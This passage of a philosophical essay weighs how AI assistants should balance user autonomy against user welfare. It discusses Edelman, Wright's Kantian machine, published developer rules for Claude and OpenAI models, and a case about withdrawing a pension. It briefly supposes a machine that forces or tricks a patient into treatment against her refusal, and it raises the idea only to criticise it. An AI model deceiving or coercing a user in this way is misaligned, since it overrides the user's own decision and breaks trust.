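This is encouraging evidence that people with different beliefs can accept a shared procedure, but it does not show that users are better off when an assistant follows the winning values. Edelman and colleagues also say that thick models are still mostly theoretical, and Edelman concedes that his interviews require more introspection than revealed preferences do and produce answers that are much harder to verify.

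The version of the approach that Edelman developed includes a partial view of a good life, though Edelman and colleagues say their approach imposes no particular vision of flourishing. Each person fills in the details, but a value has to be part of living well and cannot be merely a means.

Such a filter can exclude choices that make people better off, as in Edelman's example of Janet, who takes a soul-crushing job because it is the only way to feed her children. If she was looking for any job that paid, Edelman would not count her choice as an expression of her values. That keeps an employer from citing her choice as proof that the job is good. But the job may be much better for her than no job, and a system that ignored her choice might steer her away from it. Edelman also suggests asking people like Janet whether they wish their situation had been different, which seems a better use of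 the interview.

### Respect for a person's will

Wright (2023), in *Humanity Compatible*, draws on Kant to argue that a machine should treat people as agents who can choose their own ends and act for moral reasons, not as satisfiers of preferences. Wright describes a patient who refuses treatment because she fears the pain, though she knows the treatment would be better for her overall. A machine built only to satisfy her preferences might conclude that she "really" wants the treatment, then force or trick her into having it. A Kantian machine would accept her refusal, even if it is irrational, and would put respecting her decision before helping her with her fear.

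Russell could reply that people have strong preferences against being forced or tricked, and his machine would take these into account. Wright anticipates this reply and thinks the machine would still be treating the patient like a child who won't take her medicine. Russell's machine and Wright's might treat most patients the same way. They would differ over a patient who hardly minds being tricked, because Wright's machine has a reason to leave the decision to her that doesn't depend on how much she minds.

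Wright's proposal makes clear who decides, but it still requires a view of the patient's good. The Kantian machine assumes that she wants to be happy and that the treatment would help. Without the second assumption, it would have no more reason to help her overcome this fear than to help her overcome, say, her reluctance to take up skydiving.

### What developers tell their assistants

Anthropic and OpenAI publish rules for their assistants. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026) asks Claude to weigh what users want now, their deeper goals, their autonomy and their wellbeing. The overview of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) puts more emphasis on users' freedom, within limits meant to prevent harm. In a post on an earlier edition, OpenAI compares its models to "a high-integrity human assistant", a role norm of the kind Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recommend.

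The wording in both sets of rules draws on several theories of welfare.

| Developer | Wording | What it seems to presuppose |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Users are "capable of determining what is good for them" | The evidential claim: people are good judges of something they could get wrong |
| Anthropic | "the long-term flourishing of the user and not just their immediate interests" | A good that can differ from what she wants now, as on a life-plan, list or perfectionist theory |
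| Anthropic | Acceptable reliance is the kind "a person would endorse on reflection" | An informed-desire theory |
| Anthropic | People should leave conversations "feeling better off" | A pleasure or life-satisfaction theory |
| Anthropic | Real care includes "encouraging genuine connection, and supporting a person’s growth" | An objective list or perfectionism |
| OpenAI | "maximize users’ autonomy" | No theory of welfare, if autonomy is a right |
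| OpenAI | Users should make "their own best decisions" | Some standard of a better decision, probably the user's own |
| OpenAI | Models should not cause "serious harm to users" | At least a short list of things that are bad for people |

In most conversations, these standards lead to the same answer. They can conflict when a student asks for a finished essay. Anthropic discusses a similar case, in which someone asks for computer code and doesn't want to learn to write it. Claude can provide the code unless she has said she wants to improve or Claude can reasonably infer that this dependence isn't in her interest. The first exception is based on what she wants. The second could be too, but it also allows Claude to make a judgement about her interest that she has never expressed.

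In its constitution for Claude, Anthropic tells the model to draw on "humanity’s accumulated wisdom" about being good for someone, including the widely shared view that flattery and isolation are harmful. This resembles Hausman's use of platitudes to tell when people choose well. *Claude’s AI Constitution Series*, a post for the Integrity Institute by Wimmer, Ferentinos and colleagues, objects that the constitution's ethical terms are undefined and recommends anchoring them in human rights law. Human rights would help with privacy or discrimination, but they are less useful when someone wants to do something unhealthy, because recognizing rights to both liberty and health does not settle which should prevail.

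OpenAI relies more on a ranking of instructions. A small set of rules, mostly prohibitions, overrides anything a user asks for. Below those rules, OpenAI prefers defaults that users can change, partly to "avoid being paternalistic". It acknowledges that requests for help with something harmful create a "direct conflict" between empowering the user and preventing harm. Its models should obey unless the request falls into a category that calls for refusal or a safer answer. This gives the model less need to judge what is good for each user, but OpenAI still had to decide which harms the categories cover.

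### A plan that harms only the user

Gabriel asks what an AI agent should do when a user involves it in something harmful to himself. Suppose Owen, who is 60 and has no dependants, asks an assistant to complete the forms for withdrawing his whole pension. His plan is legal, but after spending the money on two years of sailing he will have almost nothing to live on.

A good assistant would tell Owen about the tax and the income he is giving up, check that he has understood, and complete the forms. It can do this without knowing whether two years of sailing are worth an old age in poverty. But it needs some idea of what is bad for people to choose which of the plan's many consequences to mention. For example, it assumes that Owen would mind being poor at 70, although he hasn't said so.

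An anti-paternalist can accept that assumption, since it affects what Owen hears and not what he may do. If the assistant is wrong about him, he has lost a minute reading a warning. Harsanyi's preference autonomy would support leaving the decision to Owen, but so would the simpler view that the pension is his to spend, even on a voyage that is bad for him. Similarly, under the Mental Capacity Act 2005 in England and Wales, capacity depends on whether a person can understand, retain and weigh the relevant information and communicate a decision, and an unwise decision is not enough to show that he can't. Restraint also matters more in an AI system than in a bank clerk, because a system with a mistaken idea of a good retirement would impose it on millions of people.

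These are good reasons to complete the forms, but they depend on Owen having a settled wish and being fit to decide. If he had told the assistant last month to refuse this request, the assistant would face the same conflict of instructions as the smoker's assistant. If he writes at three in the morning that he won't be needing the money any more, the assistant should ask whether he is safe before doing anything about the pension.

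An assistant needs a view of Owen's good to decide how carefully to check his state of mind, because that depends on how bad the result could be for him. It wouldn't check if he ordered a pizza at three in the morning. The anti-paternalist can say that asking is not paternalistic here, because this message casts doubt on Owen's capacity to decide, but the assistant still needs a view of his good to judge when such doubts matter enough to ask. That view can be modest. Death, serious illness and destitution are bad for nearly everyone on nearly every theory, so designers can agree on a list of such harms without a definition of welfare.

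The list of serious harms is less useful when the user hasn't made a request. Suppose Owen talks to the assistant for four hours every evening and gradually stops calling his sister. He is enjoying himself, and nothing on the list has happened. Hedonists and objective list theorists could disagree about whether the assistant should mention his sister, and Owen hasn't given any instructions on this point for it to follow. The assistant could ask him what he wants it to do, but its designers would still have to decide how many evenings should pass before it asks.
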